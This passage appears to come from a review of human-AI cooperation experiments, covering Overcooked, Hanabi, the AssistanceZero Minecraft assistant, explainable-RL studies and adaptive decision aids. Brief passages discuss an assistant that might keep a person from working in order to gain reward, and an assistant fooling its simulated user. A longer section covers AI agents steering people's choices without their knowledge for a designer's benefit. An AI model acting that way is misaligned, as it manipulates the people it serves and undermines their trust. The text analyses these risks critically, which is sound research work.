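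The recordings can come from simulated players, people or both. If the researchers have a few dozen human games, they can average the lists for these games and generate most partners near that average. They call the general method GAMMA and this version *human-adaptive*.

Eighty people recruited online played 60-second rounds with nine agents, in random order, in two of the hardest kitchens. In the kitchen that offered both onion and tomato soup, an agent trained directly with the best collection of simulated partners scored 64, while an agent trained with partners generated from that collection scored 88. The human-adaptive version scored highest in both kitchens, beating the strongest earlier methods by 60% and 43%.

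Participants' ratings mostly followed the scores. One person began leaving onions on the counter to save time and noticed that the agent started doing the same. Participants found some of the other agents erratic. Liang and colleagues suggest that people had led these agents into situations that never came up in training.

Earlier work had found that agents trained only with simulated partners could outperform the 2019 method, which trains an agent with a model that imitates people. In the kitchen with two kinds of soup, however, Liang and colleagues found that the 2019 method performed best among the earlier methods. A likely reason is that a more complicated kitchen allows more styles of play, and self-play produces fewer of the ones people use.

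The partners a generator produces also depend on its recordings. One of the simulated collections contained no partners that used tomatoes, so the partners generated from it didn't use them either, and the resulting agent cooperated poorly with people.

### Hanabi: similar scores, different ratings

An agent can help a team score well and still be unpleasant to play with. Researchers have studied this in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. Players score up to 25 points by stacking cards in the right order, and they can communicate only through a limited number of hints. People therefore have little besides the agent's moves to judge it by.

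In a 2021 study, Siu and colleagues compared SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, with a learned agent. People preferred SmartBot, although teams scored about the same with either agent. Because the study included only one learned agent, it couldn't show whether people dislike learned partners in general or just that one.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested eight agents with 241 people. Five agents were learned, two followed elaborate rules and one made random legal moves. Each participant played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. The first game with each agent was practice. Participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score. After each set of games, they rated the agent on statements about trust, predictability, understanding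 and teamwork, and the researchers added these into one teamwork rating.

Three learned agents were among the highest rated, all trained with *off-belief learning*. This method starts with an agent that uses only the facts of the game and has no private code, so its hint that a card is red means only that the card is red. Later versions learn to play with a partner that behaves like the previous version. The learned agent with poor ratings in the earlier research came from *Other-Play*, which stops agents from relying on arbitrary choices between equivalent options, such as giving one colour a special role. Agents trained this way can still learn other conventions that people don't share.

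The main difference between the two studies is therefore the kind of learned agent. People can understand a literal hint without knowing a code, which may be why off-belief agents did well, but the experiment didn't test this explanation separately. People don't seem to dislike agents just because they are learned. In the new study, people rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly. Siu and colleagues describe this as largely in line with the earlier findings, but it is a weaker result than a clear preference for SmartBot.

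### Why scores between agents didn't predict ratings

Researchers often choose agents by how well they play with other agents, because this is much cheaper than testing with people. Siu and colleagues had each pair of agents in a larger pool play 125 games and compared the results with people's ratings.

| What the researchers measured | Correlation with teamwork rating, all eight agents | Without the random player |
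|---|---|---|
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Variety of the agent's actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |

Much of the apparent success in the first column comes from including the random player. It scores very poorly with everyone and people dislike it, so its inclusion makes almost any score look like a good predictor. When paired with copies of themselves, the other seven agents had scores ranging only from 20.7 to 24.2, which left little difference for people to notice.

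Scores with unrelated agents ranged more widely, from 6.2 to 16.4, but did not predict ratings. The two agents with the best scores, Other-Play and a similar agent called Any-Play, had low ratings. Many of the agents in the pool were trained with related methods, so a high score with them may show that an agent fits their habits, which people don't necessarily share.

Obvious blunders also annoyed people. Participants could press a button whenever a move seemed questionable, and 43% of the presses that came after the agent had played a card were about a card that the agent could already have deduced was unplayable. Other-Play and Any-Play made this mistake most often, in 1.2% of their actions in games with other agents. But the off-belief agents made it in 0.8% to 1.0% of theirs, and its frequency did not correlate significantly with the ratings across the seven agents, so it can't explain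 much of the difference.

None of the measures predicts ratings well. The best one, which measures how the two players' actions depend on each other, had a correlation of 0.33 with ratings when the random player was excluded, so it accounts for about 11% of the variation. The score with the person accounts for about 4%. The study has hundreds of ratings, but each measure from games between agents has only seven values, one per agent, so a different set of seven agents could easily change the order of the predictors.

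### Letting people set a partner's habits

All these agents have to guess how the person wants to divide the work. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, let the person decide. In their version of Overcooked, a player can encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of three agent actions: putting onions in a pot, putting soup in a dish and delivering it.

Their training method, *Behavior Shaping*, gives the agent a private reward for each of these actions on top of the shared score. The weights of these rewards change at random from game to game, and the agent can observe its own weights. For example, a delivered soup earns each player 1 point. "Discourage" sets the private reward for delivery to −1, so the agent gets 1 − 1 = 0 for delivering a soup itself and 1 if its partner delivers it. Under this setting, it learns to leave the delivery to its partner. With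 "encourage", it gets 2 for its own deliveries and learns to make them.

During training, the other cook also has its own random, private weights, so the agent practises with many kinds of partner, much as in HSP. One network learns all the styles, so researchers don't need to build a collection of partners first.

The first experiment tested whether the agent was a good partner when people couldn't control it. McDonald and Gonzalez set all its private rewards to neutral, hid the controls and had 59 people compare it with a self-play agent, twice in each of five kitchens. The researchers report an improvement over self-play. In the second experiment, they varied whether participants could see and use the controls. People found the agent more effective and more enjoyable when they could direct it.

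This evidence concerns how people experience control, and a partner can seem more effective without raising the score. Participants may also prefer an agent whose behaviour they have chosen because it is easier to predict. Three controls are enough for a soup-making task, but nobody could list in advance every way a person might want help building a house.

### AssistanceZero: predicting the house and planning the help

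In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiment, the assistant has to infer which house the player wants to build from the player's moves alone. The researchers used houses that people had built for an earlier project, scaled them down where necessary, and kept some out of training for the tests. Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰, too many to consider one by one.

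AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can use the rules of the game to determine what a move leads to and who has won. The Minecraft assistant has no access to the player's next action or the correct blocks, so its network learns to predict both. The network outputs a probability for every type of block at each position in the grid and probabilities for the player's next action. It also suggests actions for the assistant and estimates the future return.

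Before it acts, the assistant simulates possible futures many times:

1. It picks one of its own actions, favouring those that look promising or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a likely action for the player from its predictions.
3. It works out the new state and estimates the reward from the predicted house.
4. It continues in this way until it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, and asks the network how good that situation is.
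5. It uses the answer to update its estimates for the actions that led there.

Suppose the network predicts a 70% chance that a wooden plank belongs in a certain position. Placing one there has an expected reward of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4. At 30%, the expected reward is −0.4, so the assistant does better to wait or help somewhere else. As the player builds, the network's predictions become more certain and more actions become worthwhile. The assistant can dig a foundation early because that requires little knowledge of the house, but it has to wait before placing decorations.

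After a batch of games, training adjusts the network so that its suggestions match the actions the search preferred and its predictions match what happened. Eventually the network no longer needs the search, and the assistant helped just as much when the researchers switched the search off for the final tests. The assistant did need memory, though. A version whose network kept no record of earlier moves built almost nothing useful.

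The researchers also tried hard to make ordinary PPO work. The best version was rewarded only for the blocks it placed itself, with extra encouragement to place correct ones, and it built 7% of the house. They warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own work can be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the person from doing the work first.

### Choosing the simulated builder

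Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated builders. Two learned only to finish houses efficiently, three imitated recordings of people, and three combined imitation with the kind of search that AlphaZero uses. The recordings came from 18 games, half of which people played alone and half with an experienced player helping.

A setting controls how closely the combined builders imitate the recordings. Builders that imitated less worked faster than people and predicted their moves badly. Increasing the imitation improved the predictions slightly but made the builders too slow. The researchers chose a value in between, at which the builders worked at close to people's speed.

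They then trained an assistant with each builder and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with the two efficient builders did worst, and those trained with the combined builders did best overall. This fits the 2019 Overcooked finding that an agent trained with near-perfect partners is poorly prepared for ordinary ones.

The table shows results on houses that were not in the training set. "Actions" counts the blocks that the simulated builder placed or broke.

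| Simulated builder | Assistant | Builder's actions | House finished | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 200 | 71% | – |
| Imitation | Best PPO version | 191 | 74% | 7% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 158 | 80% | 27% |
| Imitation and search | None | 245 | 90% | – |
| Imitation and search | Imitation-trained | 241 | 90% | 3% |
| Imitation and search | AssistanceZero | 179 | 93% | 26% |

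AssistanceZero reduced the imitation builder's work from 200 actions to 158, or 21%, while the pair completed more of the house. With the combined builder, which was better, the reduction was 27%. People later tried the version of the assistant trained with the combined builder.

The imitation-trained assistant first learned to predict builders' actions from 10,000 simulated games, then learned to copy the human helper from the recordings. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings, but the assistant had only nine games with a human helper to copy, so its failure doesn't show how well imitation would work with more data. The study also didn't include a comparison with full RLHF, which would have required people to compare the assistant's actions. More than half of those actions are usually movements, and Laidlaw and colleagues point out that it's hard to say whether a step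 left was more helpful than a step up.

### Sixteen people and a human expert

The 16 people who built with the assistant needed fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated it 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. In their comments, they were impressed that the assistant learned from corrections, and said the imitation-trained one didn't help at all.

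Laidlaw and colleagues say in one place that their assistant is nearly as helpful as the expert, and in another that a sizeable gap remains. The averages fit the second description better, since their assistant closes about 60% of the gap between the imitation-trained assistant and the expert. The expert, Micah Carroll, was first author on the 2019 Overcooked study and probably knows more about helping a partner than most Minecraft players do.

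The result is encouraging because the assistant had never trained with a real person, and each participant's house was new to it. But the test was one-sided, so it could detect only a reduction in actions, and 16 people are too few to estimate that reduction precisely. The action count also leaves out walking, waiting and thinking. MARLUI's adaptive toolbar reduced the number of actions but not the time users took, so placing fewer blocks by hand may not make the job faster.

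The task also suits the method unusually well. Participants had a blueprint and a practice round, so they knew exactly what they wanted, and every block was either right or wrong. People who design a house as they go would change their minds, and the assistant would have to tell a new idea from a correction.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would gain less from fooling the user, because the judge would have the task description. But the assistant would again learn to fit its simulated user. The language models that played airline customers often volunteered details, so an assistant trained with them might learn to ask too few questions.

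## Experiments on how people understand and adapt to a learned agent

The shared-task experiments mostly varied the agent and measured the team's score or the partner's rating. But people also adapt to the agent. Overcooked players, for example, apparently worked out the self-play agents' habits and compensated for them. Experiments on how people understand and adapt to an agent measure three things. *Prediction* is whether a person can say what the agent will do. *Reliance* is whether the person uses the agent where it does well and takes over where it does badly. *Behavioural adaptation* is whether the person acts differently because of the agent.

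Each can occur without the others. For example, one Minecraft player may correctly predict that the assistant will build the walls too high, but let it do so anyway. Another may start every house with the outline because that has worked before, without being able to say what the assistant does with the outline.

### Reward bars and saliency maps

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested two ways of displaying the calculations behind an agent's choices. The agent played a simple strategy game on a map divided into four quarters. At each of 14 decision points, it had to choose a quarter and attack the object there, such as a fort or a tank. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies.

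The agent estimates the long-term value of each attack and picks the one with the highest estimate. *Reward bars* show how much each source of points contributes to that estimate. The table shows an invented example with three kinds of reward (the real display had six).

| Points the agent expects from | Attacking the large fort | Attacking the small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemy forts | +70 | +30 |
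| Destroying enemy forts | +40 | +90 |
| Damage to friendly forts | −30 | −60 |
| Total | 80 | 60 |

The totals show that the agent prefers the large fort, and the bars show why. The agent expects the small fort to yield slightly more points from enemies (120 against 110) but to lead to more damage to its own side afterwards.

A *saliency map* shows which parts of the situation an estimate depends on. To make one, the software changes one property of an object and runs the network again. If cutting the large fort's health by 30% lowers the estimate from +70 to +45, the fort appears bright on the health map. If relabelling it as a small fort lowers the estimate only to +69, the fort appears dark on the size map. The researchers told participants that these maps show where the AI's eyeballs fall.

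None of the 124 participants studied computer science or had taken an AI course. Each participant saw the bars, the maps, both or neither. At every decision point they predicted the agent's target, then saw its actual choice and any explanation their group received. At the end they described in their own words how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas.

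Only the group that saw both displays wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group, which saw neither (p = 0.005). This comparison doesn't show that both displays are better than the bars alone. When Anderson and colleagues pooled everyone who had seen bars, with or without maps, these participants also wrote significantly better descriptions than those who had not (p = 0.01). The same comparison for maps was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

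The bars helped some people find a real flaw. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected penalties for hitting its own side even when it attacked enemies. The agent had learned its estimates while still trying random actions, some of which hit friendly forts, and the estimates still included those hits after training, when it no longer acted randomly. The evidence that maps have their own advantage is weaker. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying, 10 had seen maps, but so had about half of all participants.

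Predictions didn't improve over the 14 decisions in any group. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. At three other decision points, people with both displays predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly chose the enemy with the least health, while a participant with both displays tried to weigh the agent's health, each object's side and the enemies' health, and chose wrongly. People with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

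Participants predicted each decision before seeing its explanation, so they had to generalise from earlier explanations. Someone can understand that the agent maximises its future score and still not know which of four targets it will choose. A person's good description of the agent is therefore weak evidence that they can predict what it will do.

### Knowing when to use the agent

To rely on an agent sensibly, a person has to recognise the situations in which it fails, but doesn't have to predict its every move. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) studied this with a small scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II. The player defends a base with two groups of soldiers, and can command both or hand one to a learned agent.

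The researchers built faults into the agent so that it did badly in about a third of the attack waves. For example, if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers, the agent stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy. Participants played alone, then with the agent, then with it again after studying explanations of its recorded games. The explanations named the conditions behind each action, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map.

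After the explanations, participants described the agent more accurately, made better choices about when to use it, and scored higher when playing with it. Druce and colleagues found no evidence that playing with the agent before the explanations led to a significant improvement. Some participants also changed how they played, for example by luring enemies out of the bottom left so that the fault never occurred.

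The study can't isolate the effect of the explanations. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may have contributed to the results. An experimenter also led participants through the display and had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them. The paper summarizes lessons from the project and doesn't give the number of participants.

Participants' wrong beliefs about the agent were hard to correct. They had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II, whose built-in opponents rarely fail in strange ways. Some dismissed the agent as terrible after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail like that. One described the agent as "scared of the big enemies", and others saw elaborate tactics in an agent that just attacked whatever was nearest.

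An explanation also needs a consistent rule to explain. In earlier work, the team trained an agent on the Atari game Amidar, where it appeared to dodge enemies by turning away at the last moment. They tried to find which changes to the game would make it act differently, but its reactions followed no pattern. When they removed enemies or marked part of the board as already visited, its score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations. A viewer who concluded that it was avoiding enemies would have had a convincing but wrong mental model, and a clearer display of the same agent wouldn't have corrected it.

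### Choosing which moments to show

People rarely have time to watch hundreds of games, so some researchers make short summaries of an agent's behaviour from clips of its play. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested different ways of selecting the clips. Their agents played Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river. One agent played well, one had limited perception, and one had learned in training to avoid water. The 77 participants watched clips of all three and judged, among other things, how far each would get and how much help it needed.

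The table shows how closely participants' views of the differences between the agents matched the agents' results. A score of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible mismatch. The researchers compared judgements about progress with the level each agent reached, and judgements about help with the number of lives it lost.

| Clips shown | Progress | Need for help |
|---|---|---|
| Common situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
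| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Common and rare situations | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| A sequence from a difficult situation to a good one | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| One clip of every kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Clips of common situations let people compare the agents' progress almost perfectly but misled them about how often the agents died. Clips of rare situations had the opposite effect. People who saw a mixture of the two avoided both mistakes. Showing only an agent's best moments, or only its worst, also gave people wrong expectations.

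The most varied summary, which included every kind of clip, led to poor judgements and the lowest confidence, perhaps because half of its clips showed rare situations or moments when the agent was uncertain. People were most confident after watching a single sequence that went from difficulty to success. But the overall effect of the clips on confidence was not significant by the researchers' standard, so the differences in accuracy matter more.

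### What the agent would have done otherwise

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the situation that would have led the agent to act differently. Suppose Pac-Man takes a long route to a pill when there is a ghost in the maze. A picture of the same maze without the ghost, labelled with the direct route, suggests that he was avoiding the ghost rather than overlooking the shorter path.

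Usually many changes would alter the decision, and the software has to choose one. Druce and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a standard example from philosophy, in which flowers die because nobody watered them. The flowers would have survived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but only the gardener's failure to do so is a sensible explanation.

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator to make such pictures for three Pac-Man agents. One had learned to chase blue ghosts, one to eat power pills and one to stay alive. Participants had to identify each agent's main goal. Those who saw only ordinary game situations averaged 0.8 out of 3, compared with 1.18 for those who saw pictures from an older method and 1.65 for those who saw pictures from the new one.

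The new pictures helped even though many of them were probably wrong. When the researchers showed generated pictures to the Pac-Man agents, the agents took the stated action only 46% to 59% of the time. The study may also overstate the benefit of the method. The researchers excluded people who never looked at the counterfactuals, which could remove careless participants only from the groups that were given counterfactuals. They excluded 7 of 30 people from the group with the new pictures and none from the control group.

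Better understanding did not help participants choose which agent should play for them. They also had to know the game to choose well. An agent that chases blue ghosts can score more than one that survives longer, but people often assume that the one that survives longer scores more.

The new pictures did not make people more satisfied either. On a five-point scale, the control group, which saw no counterfactuals, rated what they had seen 3.77, compared with 3.20 for the older pictures. Huber and colleagues tested only whether the new pictures raised satisfaction above the control group's level. The p-value was 0.996, which means that the ratings strongly favored the control group. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the pictures.

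In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) object that two situations can look alike but be many moves apart. In their test game, an agent on a small grid has to shoot a dragon, and trees or walls may block the line of fire. Their method searches sequences of moves for a situation the agent could soon reach and in which it would probably take the other action. Participants who had seen these situations correctly predicted the agents' actions in new situations 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for participants who had seen pictures made with Huber and colleagues' method (p = 0.02).

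In this experiment, ratings only partly matched how well people understood the agent. People found the reachable examples more useful, detailed and complete, but not more trustworthy. When asked to pick the agent that suited a given aim, the group with reachable examples answered correctly 53% of the time and the other group 59%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. Every participant saw some kind of counterfactual, so the study doesn't show how much either kind adds to watching the agent.

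*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) studied explanations that show what would have happened if an agent had chosen a different action. The agents drove on a motorway and earned different rewards for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right. A video showed the agent's car and a red rectangle marking where it would have gone after its second-best action. Participants judged which of two rewards mattered more to the agent. The table shows the results for 115 people, each of whom saw one kind of explanation.

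| Explanation | Share of correct answers | Satisfaction (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the agent only | 0.31 | 5.40 |
| Video of the alternative | 0.42 | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 5.06 |
| Video and reward bars | 0.64 | 5.29 |

People who saw the combination were significantly more accurate than any other group, while satisfaction didn't differ significantly. The group with the fewest correct answers gave the highest average satisfaction rating. In a further experiment, 49 people tried all three explanations. They again did best with the combination, but 53% ranked it last, and 57% ranked the video alone first. One participant called the combination too confusing.

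The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Amitai and colleagues describe the video and the bars as each better than random. But if participants could choose only between the two rewards named in each question, guessing would score 0.50, and only the video and bars together would beat that.

Satisfaction ratings therefore can't replace a test of understanding, but they are still useful because people may not bother with an accurate explanation that they find tiring. A designer could show the video first and offer the bars to anyone who wants them, as Amitai and colleagues suggest for future work, and then check whether accuracy drops.

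### A robot that fails on purpose

People can also learn about an agent from its actions. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) had a person and a robot arm clear a table together three times. The person could put cups in a bin, move the bins or empty a bottle of water. The robot could pick up the nearer bottle, pick up both or do nothing.

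Participants didn't know that the robot had no information about one of the bins and might therefore knock another bin off the table as it moved. They also didn't know that it couldn't lift the farther bottle while that bottle was full. The table shows how many objects end up in the bins.

| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
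|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the model, the person at first only clears cups. After she sees the robot take an action, she learns the best response to it with probability 0.9 and learns nothing about the robot's other actions. Nikolaidis and colleagues call this *partial adaptation*. They also tested an alternative, *full adaptation*, in which seeing any one action can teach her the best response to all of them.

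Under partial adaptation, the best plan is to try both bottles every time, although the first attempt will fail. The expected total is

0 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.99 × 4 = 7.56

The probability rises to 0.99 in the last round because a person who did not learn the first time gets another chance. A robot that assumes full adaptation starts with the nearer bottle and tries both later, because the expected reward under that assumption is 1 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 8.56. But if people adapt only partially, a person who has only seen the bin fall moves the bin and leaves the bottle full. The plan then earns 1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6, which is less than the 6 the pair would get if the robot did nothing.

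Failing on purpose is worthwhile only if enough rounds remain. With two rounds, it would earn an expected 3.6, while doing nothing would earn 4. In simulations of many random tasks, the advantage of the partial model also shrank in long games, because people eventually learned everything anyway.

The researchers tested the plans with 60 people, each of whom worked with one version of the robot. When the robot had to infer from people's actions whether they had learned, the partial-adaptation version scored 42% higher than the full-adaptation version. When the experimenter asked people after each round what they would do next time and entered their answers into the robot's program, the partial-adaptation version scored 52% higher. Overall, the model the robot used had a significant effect on the score (p < 0.001), but asking people made no significant difference.

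The full-adaptation robot failed where the model predicted it would. In one of its groups, six of ten people left the bottle full in the second round. The partial model assumed that 90% of people would learn from the first failure, but 73% did. A few people emptied the bottle without having seen any failure, because they had time to spare.

The experimenter also helped people interpret the failure by telling them that the robot's motors had exceeded their limits and explaining how this relates to distance and force. The study had no group that heard about the limits before starting. If one sentence could have taught everyone the right response, the team would have earned 12 over three rounds. Deliberate failure makes the most sense when a robot can't clearly explain itself, or when people wouldn't believe the explanation.

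The method reverses the assistance game, in which only the person knows the goal. Here the robot has the correct table of results from the start, and the person has to learn it. If the designer filled in the table wrongly, the robot would mislead people.

### How the agent's speed changes what people do

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the person and the AI each try to keep their own cost low, whereas both partners in the bottle task want the same result. The researchers varied how fast the AI adjusted to the person.

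Game theory describes two outcomes that such a game might settle into. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can lower their own cost by changing only their own choice. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player, the leader, makes the choice that is best for them given that the other player, the follower, will then respond with their own best choice.

Suppose the person chooses a number h and the AI chooses a number m, with these costs:

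person's cost = h² + 2h + 4m

AI's cost = (m + h)²

The AI's best reply is always m = −h. For any fixed m, the person's cost is lowest at h = −1, so the Nash equilibrium is h = −1 and m = 1, where her cost is 1 − 2 + 4 = 3. If she leads, she accounts for the AI's reply, so her cost becomes h² − 2h, which is lowest at h = 1. The AI then chooses m = −1, and her cost is 1 + 2 − 4 = −1. Leading therefore lowers her cost by 4 and leaves the AI's cost at zero.

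The AI's speed matters because people learn by trial and error. Suppose the person is at −1 and moves to −0.9. If the AI hasn't reacted yet, her cost rises from 3 to 3.01, and she goes back. If it responds immediately with 0.9, her cost falls to 2.61, and she keeps going in that direction. A fast AI can therefore lead her to the Stackelberg equilibrium without her knowing about it.

In the experiment, thirty people moved a cursor to keep a circle, whose size showed their cost, as small as possible. Each trial lasted 25 seconds. The AI used one of five speeds, from never moving to immediately giving its best reply. With a slow AI, people's choices in the last five seconds were typically near the Nash equilibrium, and with a fast one they were near the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader.

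The person gained from the change. Under the published formulas, her cost is about 0.21 in the Nash equilibrium and −0.07 in the Stackelberg equilibrium, while the AI's is about 0.91 in both. The AI did best at a medium speed, where its cost was close to zero. These results depend on the costs the researchers chose. In general, if the follower has a single best reply to each choice, the leader never does worse than in the Nash equilibrium, because she can still make her Nash choice. The follower may do worse.

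Another 30 people saw a heat map around the cursor showing the cost of each nearby position if the AI stayed where it was. This moved their choices back towards the Nash equilibrium. In the example, the map would show 3.01 at −0.9 and discourage the person from moving there. With a fast AI, that value is out of date as soon as the person moves. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied more on the map when the AI was slow and they couldn't anticipate its reactions. The map was accurate at each moment, but it didn't show that the AI would respond to their moves, which would have been the most helpful thing to know.

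### Learning about an agent, or being steered by it

Participants in the cost game and the StarCraft players both changed their behaviour, but only the StarCraft players had clearly learned about their agent, because they could explain why they had changed. Participants in the cost game were told only to keep the circle small, and the results don't show that they knew more about the AI at the end.

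A person learns about an agent when her beliefs about it become more accurate and she uses them for her own purposes. She is steered when the agent or its designer picks actions for their effect on what she does. Both can happen at once. The robot's failure steered people, since the program chose it to change their next move, but it also showed them something true and served a goal they had accepted at the start.

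People can be steered to their own advantage, so showing that the person benefits doesn't settle the question. In the cost game, a fast AI left people better off without their knowing why. Isa and colleagues propose that future systems could track people's eyes and change the AI's speed to move them towards one equilibrium or the other. A company that wanted the lowest cost for its AI would choose the medium speed. By the published formulas, the person's cost would then be about 0 instead of −0.07, and she couldn't tell from the circle alone that another setting existed.

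An AI influences people at any speed, because even a slow one leads them to the Nash equilibrium. Forbidding all influence is therefore less sensible than asking who chooses the influence, for whose benefit, and whether the person can find out about it and refuse.

Researchers could test for learning by changing the task so that an accurate belief and a habit lead to different actions. In the table-clearing task, they could replace the farther bottle with a visibly smaller one that the robot can lift when full. Someone who had learned about the weight limit would leave the water in it, while someone who had only picked up a routine would empty it anyway. In the cost game, they could explain the effect of each speed and let participants choose one. If people kept the setting they had been using, that would be some evidence that they accepted its influence.

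Even this wouldn't detect a change in what people want. The reader in Carroll and colleagues' hypothetical news app might predict the app perfectly and, after reading gossip for a while, choose to keep it as it is. Her tastes would have changed over weeks or months, whereas the cost game took 10 to 15 minutes and the saliency-map experiment took two hours. Sessions this short can show that people misunderstand an agent or adjust to it, but not whether the adjustment lasts or how it affects their goals.

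## Trials of decision aids and conversational assistants

Many AI systems only give advice, and a person makes the decision. People often follow such advice when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right, and explanations generally don't prevent this. Most decision aids offer the same kind of help with every decision. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) instead used reinforcement learning to choose the kind of help for each one.

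### Choosing what help to show

Participants chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person. Daniel, for example, is a 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. Pilates and yoga would improve his flexibility more than running and rope skipping. An expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement, had picked the better set for each person.

A simulated AI gave the advice, and a learned agent chose how much of it to show. The agent had four actions:

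- show nothing
- show only an explanation, such as "pilates supports flexibility goals"
- show a recommendation with the explanation
- offer a button that reveals both

The simulated AI recommended the worse set in about a quarter of the questions. In those questions, it gave a true but unhelpful explanation, for example that running would let the person exercise as hard as they could.

The agent based its choice on five facts, which together make 64 possible states.

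| What the agent used | Possible values |
|---|---|
| The participant's need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking | Low or high |
| What the question depends on | Intensity, goal, safety or medical condition |
| The participant's earlier answers on that topic | Mostly right or not |
| The participant's score on three questions at the start | Low or high |
| The AI's recommendation for this question | Correct or incorrect |

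The reward combined the current answer with the participant's own learning:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the participant answers the current question correctly, and d is 1 if they later answer a test question on the same topic correctly without help. The weight λ sets how much learning counts. At λ = 0.5, help that leads to a right answer now and a wrong one on the later test earns 0.5.

The value of d isn't known when the agent shows the help. Buçinca and colleagues could still use it because they trained the agent on recorded data (*offline reinforcement learning*) that already included the later test results. They recorded 142 people, who each answered 24 questions with help assigned more or less at random and nine without help. They applied Q-learning, the algorithm that Sophie the baking robot had used. The recordings contain 3,408 assisted decisions for 256 combinations of state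 and action, or about 13 per combination, which isn't much for detecting an effect on learning.

They could have trained the agent with simulated users, but they thought the field did not yet understand well enough how people use advice. For example, researchers had once assumed that explanations would teach people when to rely on an AI.

The agent trained for accuracy (λ = 0) mostly showed the recommendation when it was correct and hid it when it was wrong. For people with a low need for cognition, it sometimes offered the button instead of hiding wrong advice, probably because this group pressed the button only 21% of the time in the recordings, compared with 52% for the others, so offering it was nearly the same as showing nothing. The agent trained for learning (λ = 1) more often gave this group an explanation without a recommendation, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

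### Better decisions, but little extra learning

Buçinca and colleagues tested the agents in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. In both, they compared the agents with the usual design, which always shows a recommendation and an explanation. The second experiment also included a version that always showed only the explanation, one that chose the help at random, and an agent trained for both accuracy and learning.

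| Comparison | 316 people | 964 people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy agent led to more correct answers than the usual design | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy agent led to more correct answers than the learning agent | Only with a high need for cognition | Yes |
| Learning agent taught people more than the usual design | No | No |
| Learning agent taught people more than the accuracy agent | Only with a low need for cognition | No |

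With the accuracy agent, some groups of participants did better than either they or the AI did alone. In the first experiment, participants with a high need for cognition answered 75% of the questions correctly, compared with 59% without help and 71% for the AI alone. In the second, participants with a low need for cognition answered 77% correctly, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

However, the agent's state included whether the recommendation was correct, which no real system would have. Because there were only two options, a program with this information could score 100% by choosing the other option whenever the recommendation was wrong. The comparison with the AI's 71% or 73% is therefore uneven. Buçinca and colleagues call this design unrealistic and say that it made the experiment easier to interpret. A press notice from Harvard's engineering school describes the agent as accounting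 for "how confident the AI model is". A real system would have to use such an estimate, and would sometimes hide good advice and show bad advice.

The experiments show that an agent can learn from a modest set of recordings when to withhold help, but they give much less support to the idea that it can learn to teach. In the second experiment, participants had help on only 15 questions instead of 21, which left fewer chances to learn. The explanations gave facts about exercise, but the hard part of the task was weighing a person's goals against their preferences. The whole session took about 14 minutes, so even a clear gain wouldn't have shown that anyone's skills improved for long.

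In the larger experiment, participants with a high need for cognition felt they had learned more with the accuracy agent than with the learning agent, but their test scores didn't differ significantly between the two agents.

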